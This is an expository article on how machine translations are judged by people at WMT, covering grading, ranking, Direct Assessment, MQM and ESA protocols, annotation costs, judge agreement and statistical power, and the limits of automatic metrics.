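# Inferring translation quality from few and inconsistent human judgements

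## How people judge translations

In human evaluation of machine translation, people read the output of translation programs and judge how good it is. Developers use these judgements to decide which program is better and to check automatic scoring methods. People have to do this work because a sentence has many correct translations and nobody can list them all in advance. However, judges cost money, so most translations receive few judgements or none, and two competent judges often give the same translation different marks. Researchers have therefore turned to statistical models that treat a translation's quality as an unknown quantity and estimate it from the judges' ranks and scores.

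Most of the public data come from WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, which began as a workshop in 2006. In its shared tasks, research groups translate the same unseen texts and the organisers collect judgements of the translations. A segment is the unit of text that a judge assesses. For years it was usually one sentence, but in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) cut their documents into segments of one or more paragraphs, aiming for about 100 words each. A system is a translation program, or a human translator whose work the organisers enter alongside the programs. An item is one system's translation of one segment.

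### One sentence, judged several ways

Take the German sentence *Die Ärztin riet dem Patienten, das Medikament nicht mehr zu nehmen*, and three invented translations of it:

- A: The doctor advised the patient to stop taking the medicine.
- B: The doctor gave to the patient the advice to take the medicine no longer.
- C: The doctor advised the patient to take the medicine.

A is correct. B is clumsy but keeps the meaning, while C reads perfectly well and reverses the advice.

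In the oldest WMT method, a judge grades each translation on two five-point scales, one for adequacy (how much of the meaning survives) and one for fluency (how good the English is). A would get 5 for both, B perhaps 5 for adequacy and 3 for fluency, and C perhaps 2 for adequacy and 5 for fluency. The two grades distinguish an accurate but clumsy translation from a fluent but inaccurate one, but they don't determine how much weight each grade should get. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) traces this method to the first WMT campaign in 2006, and the organisers kept it in 2007.

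In 2008, Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues stopped asking judges to grade translations because they had found the grades slow to collect and inconsistent. In *Further Meta-Evaluation of Machine Translation*, judges instead ranked translations of whole sentences "from Best to Worst relative to the other choices", with ties allowed. Judges usually saw five translations at a time. Suppose a judge ranks the translations from five systems, putting A first, D second, B third, and C and E together in fourth place. This ranking gives ten pairwise comparisons, nine with a winner and one tie, but it does not show whether B is nearly as good as D or much worse. B's rank also depends on which other translations are on the screen. Most language pairs had more than five systems, and the organisers chose five at random for each screen, so the same translation would have come first if the other four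 had been worse.

Direct Assessment (DA), which Yvette Graham and colleagues proposed in 2013, has no neighbours at all. The judge sees one item and gives it a score from 0 to 100, say 97 for A, 72 for B and 25 for C. Now the distances are visible, provided that judges use the scale alike. A more cautious judge might give 80, 65 and 45 and mean much the same. For this reason WMT has published a standardised score next to the raw one:

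z = (score − the judge's own mean) / the judge's own standard deviation

Standardising each judge's scores removes a judge's habit of scoring high or low, but it also removes real differences in quality if that judge received mostly poor translations. From 2022 the WMT organisers added verbal descriptions to the scale, adapted from the Scalar Quality Metric (SQM), which runs from 0 to 6. A 4 on the SQM, for example, means that the translation keeps most of the meaning and has few grammar mistakes.

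None of these methods records why B lost points. Freitag and colleagues reason that every score or ranking rests on errors the judge has noticed, so they ask the judge to record those errors. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a professional translator highlights each error and gives it a category (accuracy, fluency, terminology, style or locale, each with subcategories) and a severity. A fixed table converts these marks into a penalty. In their version, judges mark at most five errors per segment. A major error adds 5 points to the penalty, a minor error 1, a minor punctuation error 0.1, and a segment too garbled to analyse 25. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors, and 5 gave the best balance between a stable ranking of systems and the ability to tell systems apart.

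Under this scheme, A has a penalty of 0. B might have a penalty of 2, for one minor style error ("gave to the patient the advice") and one minor fluency error ("take the medicine no longer"). C has a penalty of 5 for one major accuracy error. But under this scheme grammatical errors are major and only smaller imperfections are minor, so a stricter judge could call B's word order a major error. B's penalty would then be 6, which ranks the harmless translation below the harmful one.

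Error Span Annotation (ESA) combines features of DA and MQM. In *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024), judges highlighted errors as minor or major, without categorizing them, then scored the whole segment from 0 to 100 with the marks still in view. Because judges mark the translation, they need a special tag for anything left out. In C, a judge would use that tag, marked major, for the missing *nicht mehr*, and might give a score of 20. B would get two minor marks and perhaps a 75.

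One could compute a score from the ESA marks as in MQM, with −5 for each major error and −1 for each minor one. The authors prefer the judge's own score for two reasons. First, repeating a text and its flawed translation doubles the computed penalty, although the quality is unchanged. Second, one mistake can lead to several marks. In their example, a system translating "I've entered the burrata dimension" into German used the verb for typing something in, which also made the auxiliary wrong. The judge marked both words but still gave the segment 70.

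The newest variant, contrastive ESA (cESA), again shows judges several translations of the same document side by side (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026, *Contrastive ESA*). The judge marks errors in each translation and scores it in steps of five points against written anchors. For example, 85 to 100 means that little or no proofreading is needed, and 45 to 60 means that the text is usable only after substantial revision. Judges may also return to earlier screens and change their answers. A later section discusses whether this produces better data than judging one item at a time.

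The table sets out what each method would yield for translation B and when WMT used it.

| Method | Judgement of B | Information | Use at WMT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy and fluency grades | 5 and 3 | Order and coarse distance; meaning apart from form | 2006–2007 |
| Ranking of five | Third | Order only | 2008–2016 |
| DA | 72 | Order and distance | In use from 2016, official from 2017; with SQM descriptions 2022–2023 |
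| MQM | Minor style error, minor fluency error; penalty 2 | Order, distance, and the place, type and severity of each error | Task for automatic metrics from 2021; two language pairs of the general task in 2024 and again in 2025 |
| ESA | Two minor marks; 75 | Order, distance, and the place and severity of each error | Most language pairs in 2024 and 2025 |
| cESA | As ESA, beside A and C | As ESA, with a direct comparison | 2026 |

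*Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) reports using ESA for most language pairs and MQM for English to German and Japanese to Chinese. In 2025 the organisers again chose ESA for most pairs, and MQM for English to Korean and Japanese to Chinese. WMT (2026) then announced contrastive judging, built on ESA, as one of the year's largest changes.

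### Which system, or which translation?

The same judgements can be used to estimate which system is better on average or how good a particular translation is.

WMT mainly compares systems. The organisers average each system's segment scores and test whether the gaps between systems are larger than chance would produce. In 2024, 531 of the 997 segments with an English source came from social media, because the organisers had made every post or line of a post its own segment. A plain average would mostly have measured how well systems translate short posts, so they averaged within each type of text first and then across types. Comparing systems is tractable because each one collects hundreds of judgements, so differences in harshness between judges and from day to day partly cancel out.

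A single translation has few judgements to average. At WMT in 2025, each item received two, so if these were 90 and 60, there were no others to add. Several groups of people still need to know how good an individual translation is.

Developers of automatic metrics are the largest of them. A metric is a program that scores translations in place of a person, and many metrics learn from examples scored by people. COMET, for example, was fine-tuned on MQM marks. A wrong human score trains the metric towards the wrong answer. Wrong scores also affect testing. WMT's 2026 task for metrics includes predicting a score for each segment, and the organisers can only check these predictions against human scores of the same segments.

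Post-editors, who correct machine output before it is used, need to know which translations to open. *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026) argues that mistranslations and omissions decide whether a translation is usable without such correction, and that fluency seldom reveals them. C above is a fluent translation with this kind of error. Filtering requires a yes or no for each sentence pair, for instance to keep bad pairs out of training data. WMT (2026) lists data-filtering tools among the possible approaches to a task of yes/no checks.

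### Latent quality

Judges are trying to measure what statisticians call latent quality. In a statistical model, it is an unobserved number that underlies the judgements. Each item has a latent quality, and so does each system. An estimate of latent quality consists of a best guess (the mean) and an uncertainty, which shrinks as more judgements are collected.

Suppose that, before anyone has read translation B, experience with its system suggests a quality of about 70, give or take 20 points, and that a single judge's score typically lands within about 20 points of the latent quality. A first judge gives 90. The prior guess and the score are equally trustworthy, so the new estimate is their average, 80, and its uncertainty falls to 20/√2, or about 14. A second judge gives 65. The estimate becomes the average of 70, 90 and 65, which is 75, and the uncertainty falls to 20/√3, or about 12. After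 a third judge gives 79, the estimate is 76, give or take 10. The belief at each stage, given the scores so far, is called the posterior. Its uncertainty shrinks only with the square root of the number of values averaged, so halving it again, from 10 to 5, would take twelve more judges.

The uncertainty accounts only for variation between judges. If all three overlook the same translation error, the quality estimate settles on the wrong number and appears increasingly certain.

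Ranks can only place items relative to one another, because adding ten points to the latent quality of every item would leave every ranking unchanged. Zouhar and colleagues count this against the whole approach. They think a ranking from a parametric model is harder to interpret than a plain average of scores, and that it is better to improve the judging until a plain average is enough. That is a reasonable preference for new campaigns, but it doesn't help with the years of ranks already collected.

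### Measuring agreement

The reliability of a judgement depends on how well judges agree with one another (inter-annotator agreement) and with their own earlier judgements of the same item (intra-annotator agreement). Organisers have to plan evaluations so that they can measure both. In 2008, for example, judges saw 10% of the items twice, and 40% of the items came from a pool that all judges shared.

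For judgements that fall into categories, the usual measure is kappa. Two judges who choose at random will still match some of the time, and kappa discounts those matches:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

Here P_o is the observed share of matches and P_e is the share expected by chance. Suppose two judges each compare the same 100 pairs of translations. The first prefers the left translation 50 times and the right one 30 times, and declares 20 ties. The second prefers the left 40 times and the right 40 times, and also declares 20 ties. They match on 60 pairs, so P_o = 0.60. By chance they would both choose "left" in 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.20 of cases, "right" in 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12, and "tie" in 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04, so P_e = 0.36. Kappa is then (0.60 − 0.36)/(1 − 0.36) = 0.375. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Treating the three outcomes as equally likely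 would set P_e to one third and give a kappa of 0.40 from the same data, so two published kappas are comparable only if both define chance in the same way.

This form of kappa counts any difference as full disagreement, even 84 against 85, so it is a poor fit for a scale of 0 to 100. The simplest measure for such a scale is the mean absolute difference, often called mean absolute error, where zero means perfect agreement. If one judge gives three items 95, 70 and 30 and another gives them 85, 45 and 40, the differences are 10, 25 and 10 and their mean is 15. The measure does not show whether judges rank items in the same order. A judge who always scores 15 points lower than a colleague also differs by 15 on average, although both rank the items identically.

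Rank correlations use only the order of the items being compared. Spearman's ρ uses the difference d between the two ranks of each of n items and, without ties, equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)). Kendall's τ is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite order, divided by the number of all pairs. Both run from −1 to 1. If one protocol ranks five systems 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and another ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, two of the ten pairs change order, so τ is 0.6 and ρ is 0.8. If instead the last system moves to the top and the others each move down one place, four pairs change order, so τ is 0.2 and ρ is 0. Because ρ squares the rank differences, one large jump lowers it more than several small ones with the same total.

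Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues compared the system rankings of different protocols using Spearman correlation and pairwise accuracy, the share of system pairs that two protocols put in the same order. With 13 systems there are 78 pairs, so reversing one pair changes pairwise accuracy by 1.28 percentage points. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues tested stability by ranking the systems on a random part of the judgements, from 10% to 90%, and comparing the result with the ranking from all of them. For this comparison they used τ-b, a version of Kendall's measure that allows for ties.

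## Why judgements are expensive and thinly spread

Every judgement takes up a person's time, and how much time depends mostly on how much text the judge has to read.

### Time and pay

Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues (2007), in *(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation*, timed three kinds of judgement by dividing the time a judge spent on a set of translations by the number of sentences in it. They dropped any set that took longer than five minutes, in case the judge had been interrupted. On average, a judge needed 26 seconds to grade a sentence for adequacy and fluency, 20 seconds to rank one, and 11 seconds to rank the translation of a single highlighted phrase. These appear to be times per translation. Judges graded about 17,800 translations on both scales, ranked another 17,800 and ranked 27,700 phrases, which would take 312 hours at those speeds, close to the 330 hours the organisers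 counted. Ranking a screen of five translations would therefore have taken about 100 seconds.

Most of those hours came from members of the competing teams and other volunteers. The pace was the same in 2012. *Findings of the 2012 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation* (Callison-Burch, Koehn and colleagues, 2012) reports 336 hours of usable work for 61,695 ranks, or about 20 seconds each. That year the organisers also opened the work to paid non-experts on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks.

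Bojar, Buck and colleagues (2013) report in *Findings of the 2013 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation* that workers were paid $0.25 for three screens of five translations, or about $3 an hour at 100 seconds a screen. The 463 paid workers produced 664,000 usable pairwise comparisons, which took at least 66,400 screens and cost at least $5,500 in pay. The organisers also asked researchers to judge 300 sentences for each system they had entered, and the researchers added another 280,000 comparisons in three weeks.

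Since then WMT has moved to professional translators and longer texts. Kocmi and colleagues found ESA 32% faster than MQM, without using the trained experts who make MQM expensive. In the WMT25 findings, Kocmi and colleagues use time as a stand-in for cost. The average time per segment ranged from 23 seconds for English to Ukrainian to 101 seconds for English to Italian. Multiplying the average times by the number of judgements gives a total of about 2,100 hours for 106,000 judgements across the 14 language pairs in their overview. The 2012 evaluation took a sixth of that time and collected more than half as many judgements.

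Professional judges take longer per segment because the segments are longer, not because they read more slowly. In 2007, test sentences averaged 22 to 27 English words, and ranking one took 0.75 to 0.9 seconds per word. In 2025, judging typically took about one second per word of the source text, but segments had grown to around 100 words. In a 2026 study described in the next section, careful judges spent minutes on a segment.

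Organisers accept longer segments because a judge who sees a sentence alone cannot tell whether it fits the rest of the document, but the added context makes more work for judges. For the 2025 speech texts, judges watched a 30- to 50-second video clip as the source. For the two language pairs judged with MQM, the organisers cut most documents to at most 12 source sentences because they worried about fatigue.

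Hiring bilingual judges is the other large cost. WMT avoided it in the Direct Assessment campaigns of 2016 to 2019 by having judges rate how well a translation expressed the meaning of a human reference translation in the same language, so they did not need to read the source. This works only if the reference is better than the translations under test. In 2025, human translations reached the top group of systems for only six of the 15 language pairs that had them, so a judge who treats the reference as correct may mark down a better translation.

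The number of judges also varies by language pair. In 2025, 40 people judged English to Japanese and 39 judged English to Chinese, but two judged English to Ukrainian, and Czech to German and English to Czech had one judge each. To compare judges, the organisers gave everyone working on a language pair the same control task, and they designed each task to take about an hour. The total time spent on the control task therefore grows with the number of judges, and 40 judges spend about 40 hours on the same few texts.

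### More comparisons than anyone can collect

If n systems each translate m segments, there are m × n items and m × n(n − 1)/2 possible pairwise comparisons. Doubling the test set doubles both numbers. Doubling the number of systems doubles the items but roughly quadruples the comparisons.

The French-to-English task at WMT 2013 had 13 systems and a test set of 3,000 sentences, which makes 39,000 translations. The 13 systems form 78 pairs, so comparing every pair once on every sentence would take 234,000 comparisons. The organisers collected 80,741. A screen of five translations yields up to ten comparisons, so these came from at least 8,074 screens. The true number is somewhat higher because the organisers discarded ties. In 2012 a screen yielded about 8.3 comparisons after ties were discarded, and at that rate the 80,741 came from about 9,800 screens.

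Judges rank five items on each screen, so 8,074 screens give about 40,400 placings for 39,000 items, or roughly one each. With 9,800 screens the average rises to 1.25. If the 40,400 placings had been spread at random, a little over a third of the items would have received none, and about as many would have received exactly one. The actual spread was less even because judges ranked no sentences longer than 30 words.

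The same data were ample for comparing systems. Each pair of systems met about 1,000 times, and the organisers could sort the 13 systems into eight groups, five of which held a single system. But a translation that was ranked only once has no second judgement to check the first against. Comparing every pair of translations once would have taken at least 23,400 screens. At 100 seconds each, that is 650 hours for one language pair, nearly twice the labour of the whole 2012 campaign.

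Koehn (2012), in *Simulating Human Judgment in Machine Translation Evaluation Campaigns*, estimated how many comparisons it takes just to order the systems. He gave each simulated system an average quality between 0 and 10, scattered the quality of its translations around that average, and had simulated judges rank five translations at a time. He matched the scatter to WMT's real 2012 results, then counted the comparisons a sign test needed to separate a given share of the system pairs. A sign test looks only at how often one system beats another. The table shows his results for a variance of 10, which is in the middle of the range he found. The last column divides the 80% figure by the number of system pairs.

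| Systems | System pairs | Comparisons to separate 50% of pairs | 80% | 90% | Comparisons per pair, at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 45,000 | 670 |
| 8 | 28 | 3,000 | 20,000 | 90,000 | 710 |
| 10 | 45 | 5,000 | 40,000 | 150,000 | 890 |
| 12 | 66 | 7,000 | 60,000 | 250,000 | 910 |
| 15 | 105 | 12,000 | 80,000 | 350,000 | 760 |

Each pair of systems needs between 670 and 910 comparisons however many systems take part, so the total grows with the square of the number of systems. Going from separating 80% of pairs to separating 90% takes about four times as many comparisons again, because the last pairs to separate are the closest. Koehn writes that about 13,000 comparisons among 15 systems separate 70% of the pairs, but his table gives 50% for 12,000. Sakaguchi, Post and Van Durme (2014), in *Efficient Elicitation of Annotations for Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*,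 blame this quadratic growth for WMT's reliance on paid crowd workers, whose judgements they considered worse.

WMT25 evaluated 60 systems, of which participants submitted 36 and the organisers ran 24, mostly large language models and online translators. The task covered 30 language pairs, but judges worked on only about half of them and saw only part of the output for those. For English to Chinese, about 40 systems had translations, and judges read those of 19 systems on half of the test set. Roughly a quarter of the translations therefore received two judgements each and the rest received none. Picking segments on which systems differ and showing translations side by side can get more from a budget, as a later section describes.

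### How many judgements separate two systems

The power of an evaluation is the probability that it will detect a difference that really exists. Suppose two systems' average scores differ by d points, and the individual scores of each system have a standard deviation of σ. To have a 95% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% level, each system needs about

n ≈ 26σ²/d²

judgements. With σ = 20, a gap of 4 points takes 650 judgements per system, a gap of 2 points takes 2,600, and a gap of 1 point takes 10,400. Each halving of the gap quadruples the work.

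Wei, Kocmi and Federmann (2022), in *Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT*, analysed 4,004 pairwise system comparisons that Microsoft had run over two years, with about 600 Direct Assessment scores per system. For each language pair they looked for the smallest gap above which 95% of comparisons were significant. This was 3.8 points for English to French, where the median gap between systems was 1.2, and 3.5 points for English to German, where the median was 0.7. Of the ten language pairs with the most data, only Japanese to English had a median gap above this threshold. So most of the money went on comparisons that found no significant difference. Wei and colleagues estimate that a notable gain in statistical power would take at least two to three times as many judgements.

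They also tested whether organisers could collect fewer judgements by stopping early. In their simulation, the organisers check the results three times during collection. They stop if the difference is already significant (using a threshold of 0.0221 instead of 0.05, to allow for repeated checks) or if a significant result looks unlikely (a p-value above 0.5). This reached the power of 1,200 judgements with about 990, or 18% fewer. The drawback is that the organisers give up on very close pairs.

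A single crowd worker's score at WMT in 2021 was an unreliable measure of a translation's quality. Wei and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 29.4 points across the scores and traced only 23% of the variance to real differences between translations. The other 77% was noise from the judges, including their preferences and moods. The real differences between translations therefore had a standard deviation of about 14 points, while the noise in one judge's score had a standard deviation of about 26. Averaging two judges' scores reduces the noise to about 18 points, and it takes three or four judges to bring it down to the size of the real differences. Standardising each judge's scores would remove some of this noise.

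An automatic metric can help only with the 23%. If it predicts which translations are good, organisers can correct for an unusually easy or hard sample. On the 2021 data, even a perfect metric would have made each judgement worth only 1.3 judgements made without a metric, and a metric that correlated at 0.5 with true quality would have made it worth 1.06.

### Automatic metrics as a substitute

There is also a statistical case for replacing the judges with a metric. Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, point out that human scores are right on average but noisy, while a metric's scores vary less but may be biased. The metric can therefore pick the better system more often when the gap between two systems is small or judgements are few. They compared metrics with human scores on 1,324 pairs of systems from WMT campaigns between 2016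 and 2019. BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare a translation with a reference, was as accurate as 600 human judgements per system. It also found a significant difference in more than half of the pairs where the human scores did not.

Their calculation takes the average crowd judgement as the truth, so any error that all the judges shared counts as correct. This may be unfair to the metrics, since Freitag and colleagues found in 2021 that metrics could agree with professional translators better than crowd workers did. Bias is a more lasting difficulty, because extra text would not remove it. BERTScore disagreed with the human verdict on about 10% of system pairs, and more than four fifths of that disagreement came from its bias.

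Developers also end up optimising for a metric's bias when they build systems around it. Many systems now generate several candidate translations and output the one that a metric scores highest. Others use a metric as the reward in training. Before the human results for 2025 were ready, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) published a ranking called AutoRank in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* and warned that it might favour systems that re-rank their output. They had tried to limit the problem by averaging five metrics for most language pairs, but two of the five were large language models acting as judges, and some developers had used the same kind of judge as their training reward.

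The warning was justified. AutoRank put one system, Shy-hunyuan-MT, first in every language pair but one. The organisers suggest this happened because its developers had trained it with two metrics closely related to those in AutoRank. Judges preferred Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reached their top group in 14 of 16 language pairs. In many pairs AutoRank's error was small. For English to Italian, for example, judges also put Shy-hunyuan-MT in their top group. The error was severe for English to Egyptian Arabic, where judges gave each of the metrics' four highest-ranked systems less than 4 out of 100 but gave 77 to GPT-4.1, which the metrics had ranked well below those four. The organisers had noted that some metrics can reward fluent text in the wrong language, and this may have happened here with standard Arabic in place of Egyptian.

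The organisers used AutoRank, a ranking based on metrics, to pick about 18 systems per language pair for human judging. They took the eight best small open systems first and then the best of the rest. A system that the metrics underrate may therefore never reach a judge, in which case its AutoRank is its official result.

The metrics disagree even more about single translations. For each paragraph, the organisers sorted the systems' translations into ten equal bands by each metric's score. The highest and lowest bands that the metrics gave the same translation were at least four apart in 56% of cases and at least six apart in 24%.

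Metrics are least tested on rare languages, where judges are also hardest to find. For Bhojpuri and Maasai, the organisers did not know whether the learned metrics worked, so they used chrF++, which counts the characters and words a translation shares with a reference, even though they had found that it agreed poorly with human judgement. The human scores for Maasai are also hard to trust, because the four judges agreed little with one another and gave the professional human translations 9.6 out of 100.

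Researchers also still need human judgements to check newer automatic judges, and those judgements can be sparse. For *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026), professional translators marked errors in machine-translated test questions as a reference for checking language models' error marks. The questions were available in 20 European languages, but the translators covered nine, with one translator per language.

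## How and why judges disagree

When two WMT judges compared the same pair of translations in 2012, they chose the same verdict (left better, right better, or tie) 57% of the time. The figure was 58% in 2007 and 2008.

### Agreement on grades and ranks

The 2007 judges both graded and ranked translations, so the organisers could compare the two methods. Two judges gave the same fluency grade to 40% of translations and the same adequacy grade to 38%. With five grades, they would agree 20% of the time by chance, so the kappas were 0.25 and 0.23. When judges ranked translations, two judges reached the same verdict on 58% of pairs, against one third by chance, for a kappa of 0.37. When judges saw the same item twice, they repeated their fluency grade 63% of the time, their adequacy grade 57% and their verdict on a pair 75%, with kappas of 0.54, 0.47 and 0.62.

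From 2008 WMT kept only the ranks. The table shows how often verdicts matched in each year's sentence rankings, with two versions of kappa.

| Year | Two judges: same verdict | Kappa, as published | Kappa, chance fixed at 1/3 | One judge twice: same verdict | Kappa, as published | Kappa, chance fixed at 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 58.2% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 74.9% | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 2008 | 57.8% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 69.1% | 0.54 | 0.54 |
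| 2009 | 54.9% | 0.32 | 0.32 | 70.7% | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 2010 | 62.6% | 0.44 | 0.44 | 73.4% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2011 | 56.1% | 0.32 | 0.34 | 68.5% | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| 2012 | 56.8% | 0.28 | 0.35 | 67.1% | 0.46 | 0.51 |

From 2008 to 2012, the share of matching verdicts between judges fell by one percentage point, but the published kappas fell by almost a quarter, mainly because the organisers changed how they calculated chance agreement. Until 2010 they assumed that the three verdicts were equally likely. From 2011 they counted how often judges actually declared ties, which was less than a third of the time, and this raised the agreement expected by chance to 0.40 in 2012.

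The rows for 2010 and 2011 leave out comparisons with the human reference, which the organisers mixed in with the systems in those years. Judges usually ranked the reference first, so including it raises the share of matching verdicts to 66% in 2010 and 60% in 2011.

The 2013 figures are not in the table because Bojar and colleagues moved to new software and calculated agreement slightly differently. When they recalculated the earlier years to match, the kappa for English to Spanish in 2012 rose from 0.18 to 0.25 for the same judgements. In 2013 the kappas ranged from 0.17 to 0.30 across ten language pairs. Researchers agreed with one another more (0.32 to 0.46) than paid crowd workers did (0.08 to 0.32). The organisers could not tell whether this was because the workers were rushing or because the researchers shared habits from judging systems they knew well.

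Agreement also depends on the systems being compared. In 2011 the kappa without references was 0.26 for German to English, where many of the 20 systems were close in quality, and 0.48 for Spanish to English, where two of the 15 systems were very weak. A low kappa can therefore result from similar systems rather than careless judges.

High agreement does not prove that judges are measuring the right thing. In 2008 Callison-Burch and colleagues also asked judges to say yes or no to whether the translation of a short phrase was acceptable. Two judges gave the same answer 82% of the time (a kappa of 0.64, with chance at one half), and judges repeated their own earlier answer 93% of the time. But the phrase judgements ordered the systems differently from the sentence rankings, with an average correlation of only 0.51.

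### Agreement on scores and marked errors

In the 2021 crowd scores for Direct Assessment, 23% of the variance reflects real differences between translations. If the rest is independent noise, two workers' scores for the same translations should correlate at about 0.23.

Freitag and colleagues compared how severely their six professional translators marked errors under MQM. Each translator marked a similar number of segments from every system, so their average penalties should have been close, but they ranged from 1.69 to 2.45 points per segment for English to German and from 3.50 to 6.27 for Chinese to English. Some of this spread may come from the texts, since the translators did not all mark the same documents. Differences within a category were proportionally larger. For fluency errors, one Chinese-to-English translator gave 1.13 penalty points per segment and another gave 0.33.

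Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) measured how well judges agree on ESA error marks in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*. Three judges marked the errors in each of 3,976 English-to-Russian translations, and on average 59% of the errors that one judge marked overlapped with another judge's marks. The calculation counts the overlap as complete where a judge marked nothing, and it doesn't correct for marks that overlap by chance.

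A correlation of 0.23, a range of penalties, an overlap of 59% and a kappa of 0.28 are on different scales and cannot be converted into one another, so we cannot use them to tell whether judges agree more today than they did in 2007.

### Where the disagreement comes from

A judge who sees the same pair of translations again often changes the verdict. In 2012 two judges differed on 43% of pairs, and a single judge differed from an earlier verdict on 33%, about three quarters as many. In the other years in the table this share was between 60% and 73%. Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2012) also found low consistency when the same judge compared the same two translations twice. Most of the disagreement over ranks therefore comes from judges being inconsistent with themselves, often over translations that are nearly equal in quality, and the rest comes from differences between judges.

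Judges who agree about a translation may still use the scale differently. Two judges may both find translation B from the first section, "The doctor gave to the patient the advice to take the medicine no longer", clumsy but correct, yet one gives it 72 and the other, who spreads scores more widely, gives it 50. Standardising each judge's scores removes much of this difference, and it works better the more items the judge has scored. The 2007 data suggest that scale use was not the main cause of disagreement. When the organisers converted each judge's grades into rankings, which removes differences in scale use, kappa rose only from 0.25 to 0.28 for fluency and from 0.23 to 0.31 for adequacy.

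Some judges are stricter than others. Under MQM, B's penalty is 2 or 6 depending on how severely a judge marks its word order. With many judges, these differences average out. They also cancel when the same judge marks every system's translation of a sentence, and Freitag and colleagues recommend assigning the work that way where possible. They do not cancel when a translation has only one judge, whose strictness is unknown.

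*Missed errors.* Translation C, "The doctor advised the patient to take the medicine", reverses the advice in perfect English. A judge who skims it may give it 95. Averaging more judgements doesn't correct this, because every miss raises the score. Suppose each judge has a 30% chance of noticing the reversal, and those who notice it deduct 5 points. The average deduction over many judges then approaches 1.5 points instead of 5. Pooling all the marks instead of averaging them would catch the error more often (83% of the time with five judges), but it would also include every mark made by mistake.

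Judges' ratings can change with fatigue and with the order in which they see translations. A judge who would catch the reversed advice in the first segment may miss it in the fortieth, and B may look good after several garbled translations. Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020), in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, suspected that their judges' performance had shifted over time, but they did not measure it. Freitag and colleagues shuffled the documents and systems differently for each judge so that such effects average out. If every judge saw the systems in the same order, adding judges would not remove the disadvantage of whichever system came last.

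Lack of context can cause judges to disagree. In the study by Läubli and colleagues, one machine translation calls an event in Hong Kong the "2016 Ullambana Cultural Festival" and, in the next sentence, the "2016 Python Cultural Festival". A judge who gets the two sentences separately, among sentences from other articles, cannot see that the name has changed.

Läubli and colleagues tested how context affects judgements of translation quality, using Chinese news translated into English by a professional and by a machine. Professional translators chose the version closer in meaning to the source. They saw some texts as isolated sentences and others as whole articles, but never the same text both ways. For isolated sentences, they preferred the machine in 49.5% of cases and the human in 41.4%, a difference that could be chance. For whole articles, they preferred the human in 52% of cases and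 the machine in 37%, which was statistically significant. Another group judged only the quality of the English. They preferred the machine in 31.7% of cases for isolated sentences and 22.0% for whole articles, with more ties but no greater preference for the human. More judgements of isolated sentences would have reduced the random error but not the error from missing context.

Judges can disagree because they interpret the source text differently. The German sentence *Der Arzt sprach mit dem Patienten, weil er besorgt war* does not make clear whether the doctor or the patient was worried, so judges may disagree about whether a translation that names the patient is correct. Judges also differ over how much an awkward phrase should count against a small loss of meaning. Collecting more judgements shows how opinion is divided, but the average can mislead. If half the judges give 90 and half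 give 40, the mean is 65, a score that no judge gave.

### How expertise changes the ranking

Freitag and colleagues tested whether the kind of judge changes the result as well as the amount of noise. They chose ten "systems", including human translators, from WMT 2020 for each of two language pairs, and collected three new sets of judgements of their outputs. Crowd workers scored each segment from 0 to 6, six professional translators scored on the same scale, and six other professionals marked errors under MQM. Each professional panel gave three judgements per segment. The table shows how the ten English-to-German systems ranked in the original WMT evaluation and in the new ones. Human-A, Human-B and Human-P are human translations.

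| System | WMT 2020 | Crowd, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | Professionals, MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Human-A | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Human-P | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Tohoku-AIP-NTT | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| OPPO | 2 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| eTranslation | 9 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Tencent | 6 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Huoshan | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Online-B | 5 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Online-A | 8 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The WMT and MQM rankings differ on the order of 16 of the 45 pairs of systems. Seven of those pairs involve Human-P, a translation that linguists made by paraphrasing an existing one as freely as they could. It ranked last at WMT but third under MQM, ahead of every machine translation system. Freitag and colleagues infer that less expert judges favour literal translations, which are easier to check against the source.

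For Chinese to English, 18 of the 36 comparable pairs change order. Both professional panels ranked the professional translation Human-B above all eight machines, but WMT's crowd workers, who compared each translation with a reference and did not read the Chinese, ranked it below all eight.

The choice of judges changed the ranking more than the choice of protocol did. The crowd workers and one professional panel used the same scale, so comparing them separates the effect of the judges from that of the protocol. For English to German, the crowd workers put the best human translation 0.20 points above the best machine translation, while the professionals put it 1.21 points above. The two professional panels used different protocols but produced nearly the same order.

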